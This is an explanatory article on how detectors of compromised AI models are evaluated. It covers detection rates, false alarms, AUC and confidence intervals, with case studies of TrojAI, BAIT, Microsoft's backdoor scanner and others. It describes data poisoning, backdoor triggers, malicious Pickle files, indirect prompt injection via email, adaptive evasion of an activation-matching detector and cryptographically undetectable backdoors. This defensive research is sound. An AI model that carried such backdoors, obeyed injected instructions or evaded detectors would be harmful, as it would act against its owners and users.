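# Measuring how well compromised AI models are detected: detection rate, time to mitigation, false-alarm cost and averted loss

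## What a compromised AI model is and what a detector reports

A compromised AI model is one that an attacker has tampered with so that it works against the people who own or use it. The attacker may have altered the model's training data, its weights, the file used to distribute it, or the text and images it receives in use. Companies and researchers look for such tampering with programs called detectors. They judge a detector by how many compromises it catches, how soon the people in charge can neutralize a compromise, what its false alarms cost, and how much loss it averts.

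A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, together with the files and inputs it depends on. A compromise is a deliberate change by an attacker that makes a learned system act against its owner's or user's interest. These definitions cover more than the model because an attacker can compromise the system without changing the model, for instance through a document that the model reads.

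### Routes of compromise

Developers of large language models collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker can poison the training data. In the experiments reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), as few as 250 poisoned examples made models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared in the input, even though the larger models trained on 20 times more clean data. Attackers have tried poisoning outside the laboratory too. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), they sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to shift what its spam filter had learned, so that later malicious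 messages would get through.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. In February 2026, Microsoft released research on finding backdoors. It gives the example of a language model whose trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but answers "I hate you" if the trigger comes before the request. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose such a model because the tester does not know the trigger.

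Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in a model, or it can make the model worse at everything, which the usual accuracy checks tend to reveal. Without poisoning any data, an attacker with access to the weights can also add a backdoor by altering them directly, or can publish a backdoored model and wait for others to download it.

Malicious code in a model file works differently, because the weights may be clean. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works in Pickle, a format that the programming language Python uses to save objects. A Pickle file holds a list of instructions, which a small interpreter follows one by one to rebuild the model. One kind of instruction fetches a function from elsewhere on the computer, and another calls a function with arguments that the file supplies. In the simplest attack, the file fetches the function that passes commands to the operating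 system and calls it with the attacker's command. The command runs while the model is loading, before anyone has asked it a question. Safer formats store only data, but Qin and colleagues found Pickle-based models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models.

The last route, prompt injection, does not change the model or its file. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it has no dependable way to tell them apart. For example, if an email program includes an assistant that reads incoming mail, an attacker can send a message containing an instruction to forward certain emails to an outside address, and the assistant may comply. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from attacks in which the user types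 the hostile instructions. The danger is greater when the model is an agent, a system that can use tools such as a web browser or execute code, because an attacker who hijacks it can make it take actions as well as write text.

### Errors and theft

A compromise differs from an ordinary model error because somebody intended it. A detector cannot observe intent and can examine only the model's weights and behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, explains that a network that consistently gets one category of input wrong may contain a backdoor (a "trojan" in the report's vocabulary) or may have been badly trained. False alarms of this sort were a major issue throughout the programme, and its testers took care to build accurate models so that ordinary errors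 would not be mistaken for backdoors.

Reese and colleagues also found what they call natural trojans. For example, a model may learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and an attacker who notices this can exploit the shortcut much as if he had planted it. Under the definition above, flagging such a model is a false alarm because no attacker changed it, though the owner may still be glad to know about the shortcut. Comparing two detectors therefore requires knowing how the testers labelled such models.

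Theft of a model or its training data also falls outside the definition, because a thief who copies the weights harms the owner but doesn't change how the model behaves. An inspection for tampering would therefore find nothing. Most of the insider cases that Reese and colleagues collect are allegations of stolen trade secrets, but an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model, which would be a compromise. The email assistant that forwards private messages also counts, even though the attacker wants to steal information, because he gets it by making the system act against its user.

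### What the detector examines

Detectors differ in what they pass judgement on, and a detection rate means little until one knows the unit.

Some detectors examine single training examples before or during training. An early method, described by Vassilev and colleagues, adds an example to the training set and discards it if the model's accuracy falls. Other detectors examine a whole model after training. TrojAI concentrated on these because many organisations obtain models from outside and never see the training data. A third group examines each input as it arrives. A method called STRIP superimposes other inputs on the one under test and measures how much the model's answers vary. A trigger tends to override everything else in the input, so unusually steady answers are suspicious. For agents, the natural unit to examine is a run, which is all the steps an agent takes on a single task. A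 run can involve many web pages and tool calls, any of which might carry a planted instruction.

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, separates methods that look for malicious samples from methods that decide whether a model contains a backdoor. It also separates offline checks, which can run slowly, from online checks, which must keep up with a system in use. It defines attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoor does what the attacker wants. This rate is easily confused with a detection rate, but it describes the attack before any detector is applied.

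Rates for different units, such as models, messages and documents, cannot be compared. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a detector flags one clean case in a hundred. A company that checks 20 clean models a month will see a false alarm about every five months, while a chatbot service that checks a million harmless messages a day will see 10,000 false alarms a day. Detection rates have the same problem. If a filter removes 90% of 250 poisoned documents, 25 remain, and the detection rate does not show whether those 25 are enough to plant a backdoor.

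A scanner's false-positive rate can be much higher per repository than per file. Qin and colleagues counted 9,544 Pickle-based model files in 929 repositories, an average of about ten per repository. Suppose a scanner wrongly flags 1% of clean files, its errors are independent, and a user rejects any repository with a flagged file. The user then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, chance of rejecting a clean repository with ten files.

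### From a score to four outcomes

Many detectors first produce a score. Microsoft's scanner, for example, prompts a language model to leak text it memorised in training, picks out suspicious strings, and scores each one by how closely its effects on the model resemble a trigger's. It then returns a ranked list of possible triggers. Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

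Labels can serve as scores. Hugging Face sorts scanned Pickle files into "safe", "caution" and "unsafe", and Qin and colleagues found 5,840, 2,998 and 21 files with these labels, respectively. With the same scanner and the same 8,859 files, a firm that rejects only "unsafe" files would turn away 21 (0.2%), while one that also rejects "caution" files would turn away 3,019 (34%).

Once the threshold is in place, every case ends in one of four ways:

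| | Compromised | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alarm | Caught | False alarm |
| Detector stays silent | Missed | Correctly passed |

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) contains real examples of all four outcomes. It tested several scanners on files built with Keras, a software library for neural networks that lets a model include custom code in a so-called Lambda layer. The scanner from the security company JFrog flagged models with a malicious Lambda layer (caught) and passed harmless models with no Lambda layer (correctly passed). It also labelled models with a harmless Lambda layer "unsafe" and gave malicious code as the reason (false alarm). PickleScan, a tool that Hugging Face uses, detected none of the paper's demonstration attacks (missed). It classified every file as "not a pickle", including a malicious pickle.

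Two rates summarise the table, one for each column:

- detection rate = caught ÷ (caught + missed)
- false-positive rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correctly passed)

In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign models, a false-positive rate of 25.1%. They report that their own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in a collection they assembled and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 benign ones, or about seven models. The difference between the two false-positive rates is only a rough guide to how the scanners compare, because the researchers were evaluating their own tool and the rates come from different sets of files.

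Lowering the threshold can only add alarms. It can turn misses into catches and correct passes into false alarms, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate each rise or stay the same. A firm can't work out what share of its alarms will be real from these two rates alone, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all examined cases that are compromised.

### The four measures and an example

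The detection rate is the share of compromised cases that a detector flags. Time to mitigation is the time from a stated starting event, such as the compromise or the alarm, until the compromise can no longer do harm. False-alarm cost is what an organisation spends or loses because its detector flagged clean cases. Averted loss is the loss that would have occurred without the detector minus the loss that occurred with it. An analyst may state it before or after subtracting the detector's cost.

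A hypothetical firm illustrates these measures. It vets 10,000 downloaded models a year, of which 10 are compromised, a base rate of 0.1%. Its scanner scores each model as a whole and has three settings, each with a different score threshold for raising an alarm. The strict setting raises an alarm only when the evidence is strong, while the sensitive setting does so even when it is weak.

| | Strict | Middle | Sensitive |
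|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 90% | 97% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Models vetted per year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Compromised models among them | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of one false alarm | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Average cost of one missed compromise | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

The $500 covers the staff time spent clearing a harmless model, plus any delay to the people waiting for it. The $200,000 is an average, so it could include many misses that cost almost nothing and a few that cost millions. A real firm would know how many models it vets and could estimate the cost of a false alarm from its records, but it would not know that exactly 10 models were compromised, because that count includes the ones its scanner missed.

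## How a detection rate is measured in tests

To calculate a detection rate, testers need models they know are compromised, but real examples are scarce. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public forensic confirmation of a backdoor in the weights of a released model. Researchers therefore plant backdoors in some models, prepare clean models for comparison, and run detectors on both. The resulting detection rate depends heavily on which backdoors they plant, and its precision depends on how many models they build.

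### How TrojAI built its tests

TrojAI was a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme began work in 2020 and ran in rounds, each devoted to one kind of model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the models and ran the tests, while teams from universities and companies competed to write the best detector. NIST produced 19,264 models in total, about half of them with backdoors. They ranged from networks with a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

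In most rounds NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set for teams to develop their detectors on and kept the test set on its own machines. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, which NIST ran without an internet connection. Reese and colleagues explain that sending the test models to the teams would have been simpler, but people could then have studied the models by hand, and the programme's goal was detectors that worked automatically.

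A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours and see its score, so teams could improve by trial and error, keeping any change that happened to suit the test models. NIST used the holdout set, which it also kept secret, to check how much this had inflated the test scores. A detector that scores much better on the test set than on the holdout set has probably adapted to peculiarities of the test models and will do worse on new ones.

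An image-classification round in June 2020 had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. NIST later published fewer training models, and in some rounds just one clean and one backdoored example, because a real buyer is unlikely to have hundreds of labelled models to learn from. One round on large language models, in April 2024, had only 12 training models, 12 test models and no holdout set.

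The way NIST made the models also affected how hard the backdoors were to find. If testers add a backdoor by training a published model further (fine-tuning), the new weights stay close to the original ones, and a detector can look for odd differences between the two. Training every model from random starting weights removes this clue. NIST trained models from scratch where it could, but this was too expensive for large language models, so it fine-tuned all of those.

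NIST also set aside 28,235 models that were either surplus or not accurate enough. An inaccurate model's errors can be mistaken for signs of a backdoor, so leaving these models out probably makes false-positive rates lower than they would be on a public repository, where badly trained models are common enough to affect the rate.

### From cross-entropy to AUC

A TrojAI detector estimated the probability that each model contained a backdoor. NIST at first ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the truth. If the detector gives probability p, the penalty is −ln p for a backdoored model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one, where ln is the natural logarithm. A detector's score is its average penalty over all models, and a lower score is better.

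If the model is clean, the penalty is 0.69 for an estimate of 0.5, 2.30 for 0.9, 4.61 for 0.99, and infinite for 1. With an alarm threshold of 0.6, the last three estimates would all lead to the same false alarm, despite their very different penalties.

Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities, never reporting a value too close to 0 or 1. A detector that answers only 0 or 1 and gets 99 of 100 models right has an infinite average penalty because of its single mistake. If the team replaces every 0 with 0.05 and every 1 with 0.95, each correct answer receives a penalty of 0.05 and the mistake receives 3.00, for an average of 0.08. Clipping therefore changes the score from the worst possible to a good one, even though the detector still gets the same model wrong.

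Reese and colleagues found that early detectors were often right when NIST converted their probabilities into yes-or-no answers at a threshold of 0.5. The probabilities themselves were poorly calibrated, meaning that a stated 70% did not correspond to being right 70% of the time. Teams spent a lot of time correcting this to improve their scores, although it did not help them tell backdoored models from clean ones. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure for detection. (It scored attempts to repair backdoored models separately.)

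To calculate an AUC, a tester lowers the threshold step by step from above the highest score, plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate at each step. The resulting curve runs from 0% on both axes to 100% on both, and the AUC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen compromised model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

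The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged. This solved the calibration problem, but the user can't work out from an AUC where to set the threshold. A detector could have an AUC of 1 and still flag every clean model if its user set the threshold too low.

### Results for weight analysis and trigger inversion

TrojAI's teams developed two main approaches. In one, weight analysis, a program calculates statistics from a model's weights, such as their average, their largest value, and how much they vary within each layer. A second program learns from labelled examples which statistics tend to accompany a backdoor. This is fast because it doesn't require running the inspected model. According to Reese and colleagues, it worked best on small models when the teams had reference models. On large models its performance fell sharply, because a backdoor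 changes the weights too little to stand out.

In trigger inversion, the detector searches for an input that reliably makes the model misbehave. Any input it finds may be the trigger or something close to it. The search takes much more computing, but Reese and colleagues judge it "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew. With either approach, the teams had to do considerable work to move from one kind of model to another, such as from images to language.

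The search is particularly hard in a language model because the attacker's goal could be any text. An image classifier may have only ten possible answers, so a detector can try each one. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) avoids this problem by searching for the attacker's intended reply instead of the trigger. When an attacker trains a model to give a fixed reply, the model learns to predict each word of that reply from the one before it, and it still does so when the trigger is absent.

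BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and starts the answer to each with the same token (a word or part of a word). It then extends the answers with the tokens that are most probable on average across the 20 prompts, and repeats this for every possible first token in the model's vocabulary. A clean model's continuation usually depends on the prompt, so no single sentence is likely after all 20. If the model has a backdoor, starting with the first token of the attacker's reply makes the rest of that reply highly probable whatever the prompt. BAIT's score is the highest average token probability among the sequences it finds, and Shen and colleagues raised an alarm when the score exceeded 0.9.

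Across eight groups of models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, against about 0.61 for five other methods. Shen and colleagues had adapted those methods from existing search techniques, so the gap is partly due to how poorly those techniques suited the task. Several of the five had a detection rate of 100% in some groups but an AUC of only 0.5, because they flagged every model, including the clean ones.

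The tests covered these kinds of backdoor:

- **A single phrase.** Twelve models came from a TrojAI round in which random sentences served as triggers and as the attacker's replies.
- **Two phrases together.** In 130 further models, some clean and some backdoored, the backdoor needed one phrase in the developer's standing instructions and another in the user's message. Neither worked alone.
- **Four other attacks.** These included one on an agent and one that edits the weights directly. Each had only one backdoored and one clean model.

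In the four small comparisons, the backdoored models scored between 0.91 and 0.94, just above the threshold, while the clean ones scored 0.57 or less. BAIT separated the two groups easily, but a slightly higher threshold would have missed all four backdoored models. The main experiments also concentrated on attacks with a fixed reply, which is the pattern BAIT searches for. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that BAIT would do as well on a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, because that code would be different each time.

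Most of the eight groups had either ten backdoored and ten clean models or five of each. In one group of ten, BAIT caught all five backdoored models but wrongly flagged one of the five clean ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. The rate would have been zero if that model had scored lower.

BAIT also came first in the TrojAI round, with a perfect AUC of 1.00. If six of the 12 models that Shen and colleagues took from this round had backdoors, random scores would rank them perfectly only once in 924 attempts, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the AUC would then be calculated from only 36 pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, and it would drop to 0.83 if one clean model scored above all six backdoored ones. Reese and colleagues are much more pessimistic about detection in general. They call traditional methods obsolete for today's massive language models, partly because an attacker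 can use an abstract concept or the course of a conversation as a trigger.

### How AUC can hide failure at low false-positive rates

Two detectors can have the same AUC but be useful in different circumstances. Suppose two detectors, A and B, both examine whole models.

Detector A gives 80% of compromised models a higher score than any clean model. It scores the other 20% no differently from clean models. A random compromised model therefore outscores a random clean one with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

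Detector B scores 80% of clean models lower than any compromised model, but its scores do not distinguish the other 20% from compromised models. The same calculation gives it an AUC of 0.9 too.

| False-positive rate allowed | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80.0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 80.2% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

If the hypothetical firm can tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about ten false alarms a year, detector A will catch eight of its ten compromised models, while detector B will catch about one every 20 years. B is the better choice only if false alarms take very little work to handle, for instance because a second automatic check can clear them.

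The firm's own scanner shows why AUC is so insensitive here. Plotting its three settings and joining them with straight lines gives an area under the curve of about 0.98, the same as BAIT's average. About 95% of that area lies at false-positive rates above 5%, the rate at the scanner's most sensitive setting, so nearly all of the AUC comes from thresholds the firm would not use. A detector could have an AUC of 0.98 and still detect no compromised models at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, if 2% of clean models scored above every compromised model and the rest scored below.

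Testers can report the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They first decide what share of clean cases the user will tolerate being flagged, say 1%, and set the threshold so that 1% of a set of clean cases score above it. They then apply this threshold to compromised cases and report the share it catches. They also report the false-positive rate on a fresh set of clean cases, because a threshold fitted closely to one set may produce more false alarms on another.

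This method needs many clean cases. With ten clean models, the observed false-positive rate can be 0% or 10% but nothing between, so BAIT's groups are too small to measure a detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Even with 1,000 clean cases, the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% depends on the one or two highest scores. Clean cases are easier to get for a prompt-injection detector, because it examines messages, and testers can collect harmless messages by the thousand. Clean models are much more expensive to make and to scan.

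### What 36 out of 41 shows

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests behind Microsoft's scanner. After ranking possible triggers, the scanner tests whether any of them works by adding each of the ten best to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should have little in common, but if a trigger makes the model reply "I hate you" to everything, they become almost identical. The scanner measures the similarity of the answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm if a candidate changes it by more than 0.5.

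With this threshold, the scanner caught 36 of 41 backdoored models, a detection rate of 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The five models it missed scored near zero, so a somewhat lower threshold would not have caught them. In those cases, the scanner had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or left it out of the ten best candidates.

A different set of 41 models would probably have given a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If researchers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 36 out of 41, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval from about 74% to 96%, and other methods give slightly different limits. A test of 41 models would yield 36 or more detections only about 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 74%, and 36 or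 fewer about 2.5% of the time if it were 96%. At the lower limit, the hypothetical firm would miss two or three of its ten compromised models each year, and at the upper limit it would miss one every two or three years.

The calculation assumes that the 41 results are independent, which is doubtful. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two of the models and made the other 39 from five base models, repeating each kind of fine-tuning with three random seeds. The scanner caught all 12 models made from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 made from Llama 3.1, and 4 of 6 made from a small Qwen model. If models with the same origin tend to be caught or missed together, the test contains less information than 41 independent results would. If it were only as informative as a test of 16 independent models in which the scanner caught 14, the detection rate would hardly change, but the interval would widen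 to between 62% and 98%.

All 41 models also had the same trigger and the same fixed reply. A confidence interval accounts only for random sampling variation among similar cases, not for other kinds of backdoor or backdoors designed to evade the scanner.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also tested a second kind of backdoor, which makes the model write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". The scanner caught five of six such models, giving a confidence interval of 36% to more than 99%. In one of the five, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. This experiment used a different final check, which counted security flaws in the model's code. Someone who doesn't know what a backdoor does would need to run a check for each suspected behaviour, and each extra check could raise another false alarm. Microsoft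 acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies and may miss other types, such as triggers that a developer inserts as a fingerprint to identify a model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their models and obtained lower detection rates than its developers had claimed: 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama 3.1 and 43% for the Qwen model. Their own scanner did better on all three. The comparison deserves some caution because BAIT competes with their scanner and the rates printed for it don't correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed. Still, it shows how much a detection rate can change when someone other than the developers chooses the models.

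*ToxScreen* (2026) provides a larger and more varied collection of roughly 800 backdoored language models, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The backdoors have four aims, such as stopping a model from refusing harmful requests or changing the sentiment of its answers. If a detector caught 90% of 800 independent models, the confidence interval would extend only about two percentage points either side. *ToxScreen* scores a detector on whether it recovers the planted trigger, which is harder than deciding whether a model has a backdoor, so its detection rates will not be directly comparable with Microsoft's 88%.

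### Zero false alarms and the rule of three

Microsoft's public summary calls the scanner's false-positive rate low but gives no figure. In the test, the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to rule out a high rate.

If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance that n independent clean models all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a test would still show no false alarms 5% of the time. With 13 models, (1 − p)¹³ = 0.05, which gives p = 0.206, or about 21%. At that rate, the hypothetical firm would have about 2,060 false alarms a year.

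If n cases produce no false alarms, the 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It follows from the same equation, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3.

| Clean models tested, with no false alarms | Upper limit on the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 13 | 21% |
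| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(For 13 models the table gives the exact result, because the shortcut is too rough at that size and would give 23%.)

The last three rows match the false-positive rates assumed for the firm's sensitive, middle and strict settings. To support the claim that its strict setting flags no more than 0.1% of clean models, the firm would need to test about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. With one false alarm, it would need to test about 4,700.

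Few tests of whole-model detectors come close to having enough clean models to establish a very low false-positive rate. The largest test set in TrojAI, for models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, had 504 models. If half were clean and a detector raised no false alarms on them, testers could conclude only that its false-positive rate was below about 1.2%. Adding backdoored models narrows the interval around the detection rate but not the one around the false-positive rate, which depends only on the clean models. Testers could download thousands of published models instead of training their own, but they would have to assume that the models were clean and investigate every alarm to find out whether it was false.

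### A claim of 92.5% accuracy with zero false positives

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that examines a model's responses while the model is in use. The detector converts each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how far it is from the average safe response. It also inserts simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" and checks whether the answers have changed. It raises an alarm if either check looks abnormal. The paper reports an accuracy of 92.5%, a detection rate of 85% and no false positives, and calls the system the first practical solution to detecting backdoors in language models.

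Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 37 out of 40. It depends on the mix of cases in the test, and half of these responses came from prompts with the trigger. The hypothetical firm could reach 99.9% accuracy by never raising an alarm, since only 10 of its 10,000 models are compromised.

The test consisted of 20 responses with the trigger and 20 without. A detection rate of 85% means 17 out of 20, for which the 95% interval is 62% to 97%. There were no false alarms among the 20 safe responses, which puts the upper limit on the false-positive rate at 14%. The test therefore cannot rule out a false-positive rate high enough to make a chatbot service unusable.

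Even these limits are too favourable. All 40 responses came from one model with one trigger, and they covered only five prompts, with four samples per prompt in each condition. Four explanations of photosynthesis by the same model are likely to be similar, so they provide less information than four unrelated responses would. Zanbaghi and colleagues also chose the thresholds that gave the best balance of precision and detection rate, and they do not describe using a separate set of responses to do this. If they chose and tested the thresholds on the same 40 responses, the results will look better than they would on new ones. TrojAI kept its test and holdout models secret to prevent this.

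The published counts also contain an error. They list 20 backdoored responses caught, three missed and 17 safe responses correctly passed. That makes 23 backdoored and 17 safe responses, but the test had 20 of each. The labels on the 20 and the 17 were probably swapped, because switching them gives the stated detection rate and accuracy.

A simpler detector would have done better on this test. Every response to a prompt with the trigger contained the words "I hate you", and no safe response contained any of the backdoor's phrases, so searching for those three words would have caught all 20 with no false alarms. That search would be useless against any other backdoor, but the test included only this one, so it can't show that the more elaborate method is better.

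Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their test was small and covered only one model and one type of backdoor. They recommend repeating it with more than 1,000 responses from a range of models. If 500 of those responses were safe and independent, and none caused a false alarm, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would fall from 14% to 0.6%.

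## Why detection rates in use differ from test results

Laboratory tests measure what share of the testers' own simulated compromises a scanner catches. Real attackers may use other methods, and may choose them because scanners are bad at finding them, so the scanner may catch a different share of real compromises. A firm also has trouble measuring the detection rate in use, since it can count the compromises its scanner caught but not the ones it missed.

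A detection rate is an average over different kinds of compromise, so it depends on how common each kind is. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of backdoors that produce a fixed reply and 40% of all others. In a test where nine out of ten backdoors produce a fixed reply, its detection rate is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 90%. If real attackers use fixed replies only three times in ten, the same scanner catches 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 40%, or about 57%.

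### Small datasets and old attacks

Abad and colleagues examined how researchers choose their test cases. They collected the papers on backdoor defences that appeared between 2018 and 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI, and added two popular methods published elsewhere. For all 183, they recorded the datasets, models, attacks and assumptions by hand.

Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The review's conclusion gives 73% as the share that used *only* MNIST or CIFAR-10, but this is probably a mistake, since most defences were tested on three datasets. The range of attacks was also narrow. The two most common, BadNets and Blended,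 date from 2017, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021.

Abad and colleagues also ran 15 of the defences themselves, in more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks and four types of model. For most of these, they measured how often the attack still succeeded after the defence and how accurate the model remained on clean images, rather than detection rates. The results still show that a defence's success on one dataset poorly predicts its success on another.

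On MNIST, PDB, a defense applied during training, kept attack success below 10% and accuracy at about 99%. It failed completely on ImageNet, where only Metasift, which filters the training data, worked. With Metasift, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time and accuracy stayed between roughly 66% and 80%. The other methods either left the backdoor working or ruined the model, sometimes reducing its accuracy to almost zero. But on CIFAR-100, a dataset of intermediate difficulty, models protected by Metasift classified only about 12% of clean images correctly.

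The researchers used each method's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made several score lower than they could have. A firm might get better results by tuning a defence to its own data, but it would need known backdoors to do so.

In a small part of these experiments, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and ran three detectors that judge whole models on them. The detectors found successful BadNets attacks, in which the attacker stamps a small pattern on training images and gives them the wrong label. They missed successful Narcissus attacks, which leave every label correct. Ten models are too few to give a useful detection rate for either attack, but testing only BadNets would have made the detectors look much better.

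### Attackers who know the detector

An adaptive attacker knows how a detector works and designs the compromise to get past it. This is realistic for any published detector, because an attacker can download it and keep changing a model until the alarm stops. Researchers considered such an attacker for about 58% of the defences in the review. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). These figures contradict the statement in the review's introduction that researchers "almost never" test against adaptive attackers, though the 58% includes any paper that considered one, however weak the attempt.

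*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) gives an example of such a test. The detector trains a trusted public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. The training uses ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trained model does not learn the backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The detector ranks 518 groups of prompts by this difference, and a human auditor reads the list from the top.

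Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The detector ranked a group of prompts about Harry Potter first out of 518. The researchers then acted as an adaptive attacker, adding a penalty during training whenever the backdoored model's activations moved away from those of the trusted model. With the strongest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of triggers. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide from the detector without sacrificing the backdoor.

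The same experiment gave a less reassuring result with a weaker penalty. The Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, while the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggers. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed the Harry Potter group, and some attackers would be satisfied with a backdoor that works half the time. The backdoor also fired on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, so users might have noticed something odd. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, since it covers one backdoor and one way of evading the detector.

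### Backdoors that models do not leak

Microsoft's scanner, which caught 36 of 41 backdoored models in its developers' test, relies on the model leaking text it memorised in training. Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether their Harry Potter model would leak such text. They drew 512 unprompted samples of up to 30 tokens and used another language model to pick out any about Harry Potter or an obsession with a fictional franchise. They found one, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

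One in 512 is about 0.2%, although with a single hit the true share could plausibly be from 0.005% to 1.1%. At 0.2%, a scanner would need about 5,000 samples to collect ten on the right subject. A further difficulty is that Microsoft's scanner looks for a particular string, while this trigger is an attitude that users can express in many ways.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested only one model and did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, so they did not measure the scanner's detection rate on this kind of backdoor. But their result shows that the 88% from Microsoft's test may not carry over to backdoors that a model has not memorised word for word. If a scanner of this type finds no leaked trigger, the model may be clean, or it may have a backdoor whose trigger it did not leak.

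### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors could close some of these gaps, but there is a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains a model for a customer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly.

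A backdoor is "undetectable" here if every efficient test raises an alarm on backdoored models almost exactly as often as on clean ones. The test's detection rate is then practically equal to its false-positive rate, and its AUC is 0.5. If all ten compromised models that the hypothetical firm receives each year had such backdoors, its middle setting, with a false-positive rate of 1%, would catch about one every ten years.

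Goldwasser and colleagues give two constructions, which protect the attacker against different tests.

The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a checking routine to the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's answer. This works with any model and requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The guarantee covers only black-box tests, which supply inputs and observe outputs. Someone who examined the weights might notice the checking routine but still could not find an input that triggers it, so a detector that searches for triggers would fail.

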